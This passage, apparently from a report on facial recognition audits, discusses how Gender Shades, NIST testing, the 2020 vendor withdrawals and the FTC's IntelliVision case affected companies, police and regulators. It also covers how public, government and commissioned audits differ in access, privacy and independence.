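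Reputation mattered to the companies. IBM spoke of a "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Amazon, whose reputation was also at stake, attacked the research. In the months after the audit, IBM published principles on trust and transparency, and Microsoft set up a committee on AI ethics. It is harder to establish whether these steps changed any product.

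NIST's rankings encourage developers to compete with one another. Developers use good results in their advertising, as Idemia did in 2026. Amazon, which had not taken part, also presented itself as keen to work with NIST. Developers compete on what the rankings reward, which in NIST's case is a low false non-match rate. Those rates have fallen dramatically, while the gaps in false match rates between demographic groups have narrowed much less.

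This difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that developers work hardest on the main ranking. Customers also want fewer false non-matches, and better networks would have reduced them without NIST's help. A developer that wanted to narrow the gaps could at least use NIST's results to check its progress, since it may have no photographs of its own from countries such as Somalia.

Buyers can respond to an audit by switching products or no longer using the one they have. The Home Office has bought a replacement for Cognitec's algorithm, and Essex Police paused its live system, but neither case shows that a developer improved its algorithm to win a contract. Buyers can also disregard a test's findings, as UK police chiefs did when they lowered the threshold again in 2024.

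Several proposals from American lawmakers would have made results from Gender Shades or NIST's benchmarks a condition for approving facial recognition in procurement. Raji and colleagues argue against this. They think a bad result can justify stopping a system, but a good result isn't enough to justify using one, because the test covers so little of what might go wrong. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee similarly warned that weak standards could give vendors a "checkbox certification" that doesn't account for how customers use the software.

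Lawsuits mostly change how people use a system. The settlement of Robert Williams's case restricted how Detroit police use facial recognition in arrests and lineups, but it did not require a more accurate algorithm.

### The withdrawals of 2020

People who wanted to limit face recognition, rather than improve it, also used audits as evidence. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police adoption of the technology until suitable regulation was in place. San Francisco had banned its city agencies from using face recognition earlier that month.

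In June 2020, during mass protests against racism and police violence in the US, three of the audited companies withdrew from some or all of the market:

- IBM shut down its service and said it was leaving the face recognition business.
- Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition's face recognition for a year.
- Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it.

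The protests were clearly the immediate cause, because the companies acted within days of each other, two years after Gender Shades. The audits may explain why the companies gave up this product in particular. A Quartz article summarised by MIT News attributes IBM's decision to the influence of Gender Shades, but that is a journalist's judgement.

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that inferred sex and age, so the product that Gender Shades had tested is no longer for sale. IBM's exit was less complete, because in 2023 the company took a contract to build a biometric system for the UK Home Office that matches faces as well as fingerprints.

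The withdrawals did little to make police searches more accurate. Many forces bought their software from specialist companies such as Cognitec, Idemia and NEC, and could continue to do so. A withdrawal protects people from one company's errors, but they may be worse off if the police switch to a less accurate product.

### The case against IntelliVision

Regulators can use test results to check what a company says about its product. In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision Technologies of claiming without evidence that its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was among the most accurate on the market. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that it had used images of about 100,000 people, and that NIST's test results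 undermined the company's claims about accuracy and bias.

The FTC finalized its settlement with IntelliVision in January 2025. The order forbids the company to misrepresent how accurate its software is, including for people of different sexes, ethnicities and skin tones. It lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

The IntelliVision case makes public testing useful even without a company's goodwill, because a false claim of equal accuracy is risky if anyone can look up the product's error rates. But the order concerns what IntelliVision says, so the company can comply by dropping the claim without changing the algorithm. The case may encourage other developers to test their software before they advertise it, or just to say less about bias.

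The FTC's case against Rite Aid, by contrast, rested on how the company had used its system, not on an outside audit.

### Improvement limited to what auditors test

The celebrity test covered four tasks besides gender classification. This table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each service's best and worst results among darker- and lighter-skinned men and women.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
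|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Age, to within eight years | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Name of the celebrity | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Smiling or not | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Finding the face | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Microsoft's and Amazon's systems had almost no accuracy gap on the task that auditors had tested, but gaps of nearly 30 points at estimating age. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested.

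The results fit that explanation, but age is a poor test of it. Estimating age is much harder than choosing between two sexes, and even Microsoft's service got within eight years for only 74% of the photographs, so larger gaps between groups were possible. The groups also differed in age. The darker-skinned men were 41 on average and the lighter-skinned women 32, so a service that was better at judging younger faces would seem to favour the women. Nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they might have been shrinking too.

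Of the tasks in the table, naming a celebrity is the closest to face recognition. Both audited companies had accuracy gaps on this task, though Clarifai's was larger. Raji and Buolamwini later cited NIST's 2019 results to warn that progress on gender classification may not carry over to recognition.

An accuracy test can also miss faults in a product's design. Three-quarters of the celebrities Clarifai's service could name were White and 8% were Black. A benchmark with equal numbers of Black and White celebrities, all of them very famous, would not reveal this imbalance.

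### Privacy and access

To test a system on a group, auditors need photographs of its members, and the groups that most need testing often have the fewest photographs available. Raji and colleagues took their celebrity pictures from a public collection with about 339,000 images of White people and 30,000 of Black people. They used 800 images from each group, which is 0.24% of the images of White people and 2.7% of those of Black people. They say that an image of a Black person was twice as likely as one of a White person to end up in the test set, but their own counts imply that it was about 11 times as likely. None of the celebrities had agreed to this use of their pictures.

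Reducing accuracy gaps can harm privacy more than testing for them does. After Gender Shades, IBM built Diversity in Faces, a collection of a million faces, to help researchers study and reduce bias. It took the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The photographs' owners had allowed reuse but had not agreed to face recognition research, and the people pictured usually had no say. Raji and colleagues also describe a startup that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces, without asking the citizens. Such data might well reduce errors on African faces, but the citizens would bear the risk of surveillance.

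Auditors also need access to the systems. Gender Shades was possible because the three companies sold their services online to any software developer. Even so, an auditor who signs up as a customer may break a company's terms of service, and in the US may risk prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. Police search systems seldom have a public version, and without one an outsider can't test them unless the police or the vendor cooperates.

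A critical audit can also make the next one harder. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its face recognition behind an expensive subscription after the re-test. These changes might have kept some developers from using flawed software. But business customers could still be using it, and auditors had lost a cheap way to check whether it had improved.

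Laws in other fields give auditors or regulators a right of access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo regular independent audits, and the UK's Online Safety Act, which gives the communications regulator Ofcom auditing powers. A similar power over facial recognition would let an auditor test a police system even if its operator objected.

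Giving auditors access doesn't oblige anyone to act on their results. Most audits of AI systems have not led to a recall, a redesign or a new rule. Gender Shades is famous partly because so much changed after it, so its aftermath is a poor guide to what a typical audit achieves.

### Public audits, government testing and private tests

Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, divide audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, it hires someone else to do so, and in a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the company. The AI Now Institute finds the division useful because the three kinds of auditor also have different incentives. For face recognition, it matters just as much whether anyone repeats the test and who sees the results.

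| | One-off public audit | Repeated government testing | Commissioned test kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gender Shades | NIST's evaluation | The first tests of bias in the UK's national database |
| Product covered | A service anyone can buy | Software that developers submit | The system the customer uses |
| Who sees the results | Everyone | Everyone | The customer |
| Measures progress | Only if someone repeats it | Yes | Only if the customer pays for another test |

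A one-off public audit can be quick and cheap, as the ACLU's test of Rekognition was. The auditor doesn't need the company's permission and can look for a fault that the industry has ignored. But the sample is usually small, and if the photographs are public, developers can add them to their training data, after which good results are weak evidence of accuracy. Raji and colleagues expected this to happen with their own celebrity test.

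NIST can measure much rarer errors because it has photographs of millions of people. It doesn't release them, so developers can't train on them, and it tests successive versions from the same company. Only NIST, of the three, could show that the gaps in false matches persisted as overall accuracy improved. Its main weakness is that developers choose whether to take part and what to submit, so a company can leave out its worst product. It also doesn't test the cameras, galleries and thresholds that customers use.

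A commissioned test can cover all of these. A developer may also be more willing to give an auditor full access if the results stay private. But the customer decides what to do with the results. In the UK, police chiefs knew of the bias in the national database for more than a year before the public could object.

An auditor is also less independent when the customer or vendor pays, because it may lose the next contract if its report is critical. A private test can become advertising if the company publishes only a favourable summary, as Amazon did with its test on 12,000 photographs. *Outsider Oversight (2022)* describes a related problem in audits of companies' environmental and social records, where it is often unclear what the auditor examined. A certificate that a face recognition system is "unbiased" would be just as unclear unless it listed the version, the groups, the threshold and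 the error rates.
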